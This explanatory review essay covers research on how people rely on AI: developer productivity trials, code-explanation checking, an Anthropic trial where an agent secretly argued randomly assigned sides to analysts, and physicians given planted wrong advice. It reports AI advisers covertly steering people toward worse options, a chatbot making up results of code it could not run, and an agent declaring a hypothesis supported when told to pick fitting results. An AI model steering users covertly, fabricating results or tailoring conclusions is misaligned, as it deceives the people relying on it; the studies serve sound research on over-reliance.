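*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment on how an assistant affects experienced developers' working time. The researchers ran it at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

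Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

These developers appear to have been careful with the assistant's individual answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up output, and more time writing prompts and waiting.

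The misjudgement was about whether to use the assistant at all, which a developer decides before there is any answer to accept or reject. Suppose some work would take a developer 100 hours without AI. At the trial's average, it takes her 119 hours with AI. If she believes AI cut her time by 20%, she must think the work would have taken about 149 hours without it.

119 ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 149

She has lost 19 hours but thinks she has gained 30. Her ordinary work doesn't correct this belief, because she never does the same task both with and without the assistant. She will keep giving the assistant work she could do faster herself, even if she catches every wrong line it writes. She may also promise a deadline based on the time she thinks she is saving, and then cut testing to meet it.

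The developers otherwise judged time reasonably well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. However, the researchers found no clear evidence that this explains the result.

The slowdown was found on large, old projects, averaging more than a million lines of code, and was greatest on the tasks developers knew best, so it is not a general finding about AI and programming. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a single complex task and found that AI features cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

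METR's later work casts doubt on whether the slowdown applies to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, close to the saving that the original group had wrongly reported. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

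Those estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

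Asking people how much time they save is a poor substitute for measuring it. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. People can get many more things done quickly without those things being worth much. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain in value in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result.

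Records of what people do with AI give a biased picture of how much time it saves. METR (2026) estimated time savings from seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent, and warned that the figure probably overstated the real gain. The sessions left out work the staff did without AI, and the baseline was the time a typical experienced engineer would need, which is longer than a specialist would take to do her usual work.

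The 2025 trial is still useful because it showed a gap between how much time developers believed AI saved them and the measured effect. A developer today who says that AI saves her time may well be right, but her report is weak evidence of how much time it saves or on which tasks. However, someone who cites the trial in late 2026 as a reason to avoid assistants is relying on a measurement of early-2025 tools and may be turning down a real benefit.

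### Error messages that people preferred

People can also misjudge how much an explanation helps. When a Python program fails, it prints an error message that beginners often find cryptic. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite these messages in two styles, one short and practical, the other with more background on the likely cause. Each of 103 Python users had three attempts to repair one faulty piece of code, shown with either the original message or one of the two rewrites.

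Participants rated the short rewrites as clearer and less mentally demanding than the originals. But neither style produced a statistically significant improvement in the share of people who fixed the code, the number of attempts, or the time taken. A company that chose between these messages by user preference would have picked the rewrites without learning whether they helped anyone fix code.

The rewrites may still have helped. With about 35 people per message type and one task each, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 20 percentage points in the share of successful repairs. Moraru and colleagues also cite a much larger randomised study in which messages from a GPT model reduced repeated runs and extra attempts. A stronger model might also do better, since an eight-billion-parameter model explains poorly by current standards.

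### Checking an explanation with a test

Developers often ask an assistant to explain the code it has written. According to O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, earlier research found that some programmers use this as their only check. But an explanation can be accurate and still leave out the bug. Suppose a security analyst asks for a Python function that finds the longest run of failed logins in a list, and the assistant writes this:

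```
 1  def longest_run(logins):
 2      longest = 0
 3      current = 0
 4      for login in logins:
 5          if login == "fail":
 6              current = current + 1
 7          else:
 8              longest = max(longest, current)
 9              current = 0
10      return longest
```

It adds an explanation: "The loop counts failures in a row. When a login succeeds, the function saves the count if it is the longest so far, then starts again from zero. At the end, it returns the longest run it has saved."

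Every sentence of that explanation is true. If the analyst rereads the code alongside it, she will see that line 6 counts the failures, lines 8 and 9 save the count and reset it, and line 10 returns the result. All of this matches the explanation, so she has no reason to stop at any line.

She could instead write a short list whose answer she already knows. One success followed by three failures should give 3:

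```
longest_run(["ok", "fail", "fail", "fail"])
```

The function returns 0. Following the two counters through the list shows why.

| Login | Lines that change a counter | `current` | `longest` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first login | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ok | 8 and 9 | 0 | 0 |
| fail | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| fail | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| fail | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| After the last login | none | 3 | 0 |

Line 8 is the only line that saves a run, and it executes only when a login succeeds, so if the list ends during a run of failures, the function never saves that run. The analyst cares most about this case because in it an attacker is still guessing. Changing line 10 to `return max(longest, current)` fixes the bug.

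The test takes a few seconds to type, and she only has to compare 3 with 0. To get the same result by reading, she would have to trace 16 steps through the function while keeping two numbers in her head. She needs the table only after the test fails, to find the cause.

How much time she saves by testing depends on which tests she chooses. Two failures followed by a success won't reveal the bug, because the function correctly returns 2. Trying a run of failures at the start, in the middle and at the end helps, and is still quicker than tracing the code. She should also work out the expected answers from the task rather than from the explanation, since an explanation that leaves out the last run will lead her to leave it out of her tests too.

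Tests of ordinary behaviour are much less useful for finding security holes. One of Perry's participants wrote tests for the assistant's message-signing code and submitted the code when they passed, but it was insecure. To find that kind of fault, a developer has to know that the attack exists and write a test that imitates it, such as one that calls the folder function with "/safedir/../etc/passwd".

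She should also check that someone has actually run the test. O'Brien and colleagues studied Python conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could neither run code nor open web pages. They found 450 conversations in which a user's request assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. It plainly refused in only a minority of these, and in others it made up a result. Many current assistants can run code, but the analyst can run a one-line test herself as quickly as she can ask for it.

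## Data analysts and an agent with a randomly assigned preference

A one-line test exposed the bug in the failed-login function because the function had a right answer, but many decisions in expert work don't have one. A data analyst chooses what to measure and whom to count, and two competent analysts can choose differently without either being wrong. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested this by giving 50 analysts an agent and using coin flips to decide which of two defensible options it would favour.

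### Four choices and a recommendation

The analysts worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that all had passed a test of the subject and could program in Python or R. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience.

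Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had enrolled in its advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and required it to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst received data on the farms and spent about an hour producing an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. The work involved four choices, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the options for each.

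| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare the change on enrolled farms with the change on the others (difference-in-differences) | Compare enrolled farms with the others directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Whose gain to estimate | Farms that enrolled | The full membership |
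| How to average | Count every farm equally | Give farms that produce more a greater weight |

An adviser who persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser may raise the yield per hectare without raising the yield per unit of cost. Comparing changes cancels out lasting differences between farms, such as better soil, but it assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A direct comparison doesn't need that assumption, but it gives a wrong estimate if the groups differ in ways the data don't record. The farms that enrolled may also be those with the most to gain, in which case the service would help the full membership less.

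The weighting alone can decide the result. Suppose the service raises productivity by 5% on each of ten small farms and does nothing for one large farm that produces as much as the ten together. The average gain per farm is about 4.5%, which is above the board's threshold, but the gain weighted by production is 2.5%, which is below it. In the trial, each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points.

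Finally, the analyst recommended expanding the service, ending it, or running it for a trial year. A coin flip also decided whether the agent leaned towards expanding the service or ending it.

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, explains that hidden instructions gave the agent a side on each decision. They also told it to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. One analyst might therefore hear a good case for counting every farm equally, while the next might hear as good a case for weighting farms by production.

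### How often the coin decided

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50% whatever the analysts preferred, because a coin flip determined which option the agent favored.

Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same result as an effect of 72 percentage points. On average, an analyst had an 86% chance of choosing an option when the agent favoured it and a 14% chance when the agent favoured the alternative.

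0.86 − (1 − 0.86) = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

If no analyst picked an option to defy the agent, the coin determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option either way, and the coin matched their choice about half the time. Those matches make up the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

When analysts had taken a side before the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time. The agent's disagreement raised the switching rate by an estimated 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed with them. The 60% figure is probably based on few cases. The agent gave its view first on 77% of the 200 decisions, so analysts can have spoken first on at most about 46, and the agent's preference, assigned by coin flip, would have opposed theirs in about half of those.

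The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned side shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent also made analysts an estimated 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110). By that stage, analysts had a number to compare with the board's threshold, which probably left less room for argument.

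The number itself depended on the earlier coin flips. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% excludes analysts who recommended a trial year, and patterns found this way often weaken in a new sample. Still, it makes sense that an agent that influences what analysts measure also influences what they recommend.

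IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference. With 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from experience, but the agent still swayed most experienced analysts.

### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had been paying attention. Nobody guessed that the agent's side had been randomly assigned, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

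The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, because people who have to defend a method normally give the reasons for it rather than the name of whoever suggested it. The 52% were also partly right, since the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was fairly small. Even so, these accounts are a poor guide for a manager who wants to know how much of the judgement was the analysts' own. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

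People can also fail to notice dishonest advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful. Claude Code's arguments in Anthropic's trial were honest, but an analyst who felt well advised would have had little way to tell them from dishonest ones.

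### Whether this was bias

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual idea of over-reliance assumes there is a right answer. The analysts who followed the agent didn't accept wrong advice, so by that definition they didn't over-rely on it. They could still have shown automation bias, because people can fail to weigh the evidence themselves even when a question has two good answers.

The analysts arguably behaved sensibly. They knew statistics but not farming, they had about an hour, and the agent gave them sound reasons. If an expert has no preference between two acceptable methods, a good argument for one is a good reason to pick it. She would do the same with a colleague's suggestion, and nobody would call her biased for repeating the colleague's argument to the board. Even the analysts who switched may have heard a consideration they had missed.

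But most of them would apparently have been just as persuaded by the opposite case. If an analyst accepts whichever argument she hears, the board can't learn from her acceptance which option suits its farms. On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and many probably had no opinion until the agent gave them one. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

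The second case seems stronger, mainly because the board doesn't learn that the result depends on the weighting. An analyst who had compared both weightings could have told the board that the service meets the threshold under one but not the other. After hearing only one argument, the analyst reports a single estimate with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the data but not the effect of choosing a different weighting. Three of the four choices also depended on what the board wanted to know. Whether a large farm should count for more than a small one is a question for the cooperative, which neither the analyst nor the agent was well placed to settle.

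It is unclear how much of this comes from the agent being a machine, because the trial did not include a human colleague who argued for a randomly chosen side. Such a colleague might have been equally persuasive. KIberblick compares the agent to the first person in a meeting to name a figure, which becomes an anchor for everyone else. The trial also can't distinguish analysts whom the agent convinced from those who went along with it to finish the task. Giving some analysts arguments for both sides would help, since people who had weighed the reasons should then follow the randomly assigned preference much less often.

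### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

Anthropic recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. About six of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with about three of the 50 done with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Analysts who turn down an agent may differ from those who accept one in how they write code, how recently they trained or how much effort they put into a paid exercise, and any of these could affect the number of flaws. An agent that writes routine statistical code well would plausibly prevent many mistakes, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is unknown.

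Another Anthropic study, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), illustrates how results from volunteers can mislead. Researchers who had already adopted coding agents produced more work than those who had not, and an automated grader scored it higher. Anthropic then gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted such tools. Over the next six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but submitted or posted no more papers. Six months is short for a paper, so a gain may still appear, but the early adopters may well have been more productive to begin with.

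In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with differing experience of data science used the same agent on a company's hiring test and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so this comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

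If the drop in flaws is even partly real, telling analysts to avoid agents would be bad advice. The cooperative would swap a hidden choice between two reasonable methods for a much higher risk of a plain mistake. It would do better to keep the agent's help with the code and change how it presents its choices.

### How far the result applies

The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. Such a choice is very unlikely to produce a 72-point effect, but the late registration is a reason for extra caution about the borderline results.

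The participants' unfamiliarity with the subject is more important. Nearly a third of them had no more than two years' experience as analysts, and the farm data were synthetic. An agricultural economist would have firm views on whether to measure yield by land or by cost, and might have resisted an agent that disagreed. The 86% figure is therefore probably too high for experts working on their usual problems in their own field. It may be more realistic for consultants and other analysts who often move between subjects.

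Ordinary users' agents also aren't secretly instructed to argue for one side. An uninstructed agent might mention both options, which would reduce its influence on the analyst. Or it might write the code for one without comment, making the analyst less likely to notice that there was a choice. Uninstructed agents do have preferences. When the researchers ran the same task without assigning sides, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

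For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who made each decision. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. But the analysts in the trial also made their own decisions, in the sense that they could have refused every suggestion. A record of who approved a method does not show whose idea it was or whether anyone considered another method.

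### Could a shared default produce false agreement?

A randomly assigned preference pushes different analysts in different directions, while a default preference pushes them all the same way. For example, if 20 separate teams studied the cooperative with an agent that preferred the same options in 91% of runs, and each team followed it on 86% of decisions, the agent would usually push the teams towards the same options.

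20 × 0.91 × 0.86⁴ ≈ 10

About ten teams would make the same four choices. If the teams had tossed coins, only about one would have made that combination of choices. A reader who saw ten matching estimates could easily mistake them for ten independent confirmations, when the teams had mostly taken the same advice. The example exaggerates the contrast, because human analysts also share textbooks and habits, and an ordinary agent may argue less insistently than the one in the trial. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI systems.

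The best evidence on how uniform agents are comes from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same data to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human research teams had already studied. Each agent worked through the task 20 times without human help, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

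The agents used more than one method. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 per human team. Claude Code's models differed from one another about as much as the human teams' models did, but Codex's were more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, Codex's models had a median similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for the human models. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity, which is a better description of how many models it ran than of their content.

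Running many variations of an analysis can also hide an agent's stable preference about the main model. By default, Claude Code's main model included the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving as separate factors, which none of the 342 models from the sampled human teams did. Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries, which had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams. A quarter of those teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. Although different companies built the two agents, their models resembled each other more than they resembled the human teams' models, so a second agent may be a less independent check than it appears.

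These shared habits did little harm here. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and most models in all three groups found no clear effect. But the same habits could decide the outcome for the cooperative, where each choice moved the estimate by about as much as the board's full threshold.

Other experiments found more variation. Ciprian, in *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*, describes work by Gao and Xiao in which agents given identical instructions reached substantially different findings because they made different reasonable choices. How uniformly agents behave therefore seems to depend on the task. They may be most uniform when there are two obvious options and the model slightly prefers one, as in Anthropic's trial, but nobody has tested that directly.

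When agents lean the same way, their shared view may come from something other than the data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), researchers had agents analyse identical numbers under different descriptions of what the numbers measured. In all three subject areas, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted what the model already believed. Prior beliefs can be sensible guides, and people rely on them too. But when ten teams use agents that share a belief, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than ten independent tests would be.

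Bias can also enter after the calculations. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mostly because it set no fixed rule for what would count as support. Codex's verdicts changed little, with supportive runs rising from three in 20 to five in 20. An analyst who reads only the agent's conclusion would miss the problem. This is a good reason to write down the rule first, as the cooperative's board had done with its 3% to 4%.

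### Proposed remedies

Herdağdelen and colleagues want agents to point out decisions as they arise and analysts to state their assumptions aloud. An agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering its own. Organisations often treat a signature on a recommendation as proof of independent judgement. They would have to decide which choices need that judgement and allow time for it.

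Analysts can do some of this already. Turner suggests a standing instruction file that makes the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. KIberblick advises recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones a person actually examined. The trial tested none of these measures. An analyst given strong arguments on both sides might still be unable to decide, and might then ask the agent to choose. People could also approve a long list of flagged choices without reading it.

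Another safeguard is to run every combination of choices, which an agent could make much easier. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses, a small number for an agent that fitted 53 models in an average run of the immigration study. The analyst could then show the board how many of the 16 clear the bar. If they all do, the choices hardly matter. If only the analyses that count every farm equally do, the board can decide whether it wants to count its members that way. The analyst would still have to check that the list of options was complete, since the 16 analyses would not test a fifth choice that the agent had missed.

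## Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

A written medical case usually has a diagnosis that experts agree on, so researchers can alter a model's advice, offer it to trained physicians and score their answers. Nobody could score the cooperative's analysts this way, because each of their options was defensible. Studies that combine qualified experts, random assignment, known answers and planted errors are rare in software and security. Bono's phishing trial was one such study, but each analyst saw only one attack that the agent had wrongly cleared.

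### Three wrong recommendations out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI, reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. For each case, they could read a recommendation from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, or skip it and use their usual reference sources.

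The researchers offered half the physicians ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

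Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The scoring plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave participants points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their leading diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
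|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that accounts for chance differences between the groups, which can matter when each has only 22 people. The adjustment widened the gap, which implies that the physicians who got the flawed advice would probably have scored slightly higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice.

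Both gaps understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the raw gap on the other three is twice the overall raw gap.

2 × 14.4 ≈ 29 points

Physicians would then have named the right leading diagnosis about 62% of the time after a flawed recommendation, instead of about 90%. The effect would be larger among those who read the recommendation, since about 30% of participants did not consult ChatGPT. The doubling is an estimate. Physicians who noticed one error may have started to distrust the correct recommendations too, in which case part of the gap comes from under-reliance on ChatGPT in the other three cases.

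### What the trial shows about training

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT. Hospitals sometimes treat that freedom as a safeguard, but physicians are most likely to ask for help with cases they find difficult, where they are least able to spot a mistake.

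*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. In Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues' *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), 225 physicians made harmful decisions far more often when a model had hidden instructions to mislead them. Experience gave no clear protection, even though the cases came from the physicians' own field.

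The Pakistani trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the drop from 84.9% to 73.3% with three planted errors does not show that physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. An earlier trial by the same research team suggests they may not have. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians completed up to six cases, and those who used only conventional resources scored 42.6%. This is far below 73.3%, and also below the roughly 62% that the doubling calculation gives for the reasoning score on the flawed cases alone, though the later trial's cases may have been easier.

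The trial does not measure how often ChatGPT misleads physicians in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate. If a flawed recommendation lowers the reasoning score by about 23 points and the model makes such an error in one case out of 20, the average loss is just over one point per case. In the earlier trial, access to the model raised scores by an adjusted 27.5 points. On those figures, a hospital would want its physicians to use the model, even though the patient in the one flawed case out of 20 could receive worse care. Each error may also lower scores more when errors are rare, because people check accurate systems less. The same group's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested accuracy ratings as a remedy.

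### Sixty patients and a false label

Physicians in the Pakistani trial never learned whether their diagnoses were right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied what happens when physicians do find out. They recruited 241 people through an online survey platform and analysed data from the 223 who answered the control questions correctly. All 241 said they worked as doctors, which is weak evidence that they did, though the platform also filtered participants by profession.

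Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", for which there was an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The drug's effect was the same in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

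In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

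| | Working drug, "high" | Working drug, "low" | Useless drug, "high" | Useless drug, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Treated patients who recovered, out of 30 (expected) | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels until the end. In each group, a useless drug scored within four points of a working one, so their ratings barely depended on whether the drug worked.

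The second row of the table suggests how this could happen. A physician who trusts the labels gives the drug to more "highly sensitive" patients, so she sees more of them recover after taking it. With the useless drug, she would see about 16 such recoveries in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other, and could take that as confirmation of the label. But the difference would come from her treating twice as many people in the first group. To find the mistake, she would have to compare recovery *rates* among treated and untreated patients. The false label made that harder because it led her to leave only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

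A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis can discover the error when the treatment fails. A wrong classification can be harder to notice because it changes which evidence she collects, and that evidence then seems to support the classification. Seeing more patients would not necessarily help, since she would go on treating the two groups differently.

The physicians had some reason to trust the labels. They had no prior knowledge of the disease and no reason to suspect that the AI was untested. The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other, and with numbers that small, chance alone could produce a 20-point gap in recovery rates. Someone who initially trusted the AI could reasonably have kept believing in a modest difference. The ratings of the useless drug are harder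 to defend, because patients recovered just as often without it and most physicians had about 25 untreated patients for comparison.

The result may not have depended on the labels coming from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users in an experiment that did not attribute the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, those who rated the AI as more reliable or felt more positive about AI in general did not follow the labels more closely. Physicians also learn to work within established classifications and not to challenge them without good cause, so they might have followed labels from a laboratory or a senior colleague in the same way.

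### Physicians who gained too little from a good model

The opposite error, making too little use of good advice, attracted attention first in this field. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. Those with the model did not score significantly better than those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30), so a physician who had copied its answers would probably have outscored most colleagues.

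Some of the physicians probably rejected good advice, but a score can't show whether a particular physician did. A physician who asks a narrow question about one symptom may never receive the diagnosis that the model would have given if she had pasted in the whole case. She would need to learn how to query the model, and telling her to trust it more would not help.

Later trials found larger benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage complex cases by choosing tests and treatments and weighing their risks. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, and spent about as long on each case.

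The training may explain why the Pakistani physicians gained so much more than those in Goh's study, but both groups in the Pakistani trial received it, so the trial does not isolate its effect. Physicians who score 42.6% unaided also have more room to improve. Even with the training, physicians did not get the full benefit of the model, which scored 11.5 points higher alone than they did with access to it.

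Together, the two Pakistani trials show that AI-trained physicians performed worse than the model when it worked normally, and made errors by following it when the researchers had tampered with it. A course that taught them only to be suspicious could easily worsen their performance when the model works normally. They needed a way to tell which recommendations to doubt, and neither trial shows that the course gave them one.

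In medicine, the average gain from AI is often low. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. They also treated each prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same scan.

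Someone can stop looking for evidence because a model's confidence is high, which is automation bias, and still give its prediction too little weight in the same task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found both errors in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

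Most of these trials used written cases, and physicians may behave differently in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics where a chatbot prepared material for consultations. The researchers tried to train a classifier to identify which notes came from physicians who had this material, and it did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's content. It may also mean that the chatbot mostly agreed with what the physicians would have written anyway, or that they hardly read the material. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

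### The same advice with an AI label

Researchers can test whether experts react differently to advice from AI by giving everyone identical advice and changing only its stated source. Two such experiments in 2026 found opposite effects.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and then estimated again. The result came from either an AI or an equally accurate dipstick, the paper strip doctors commonly use to test urine. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. For example, if a positive dipstick raised a physician's estimate from 40% to 70%, the same result from the AI would raise it to about 58%. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI.

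This is clearer evidence of under-reliance than Goh's, because everyone received the information and only the label differed. Some of the extra trust in dipsticks may come from years of using them. Despite the physicians' scepticism about the AI, its signal led to more antibiotic prescriptions overall. Those who used the signal overlooked that its positive and negative results were not equally informative, and when they also saw a second result that added nothing new, they counted it as fresh evidence.

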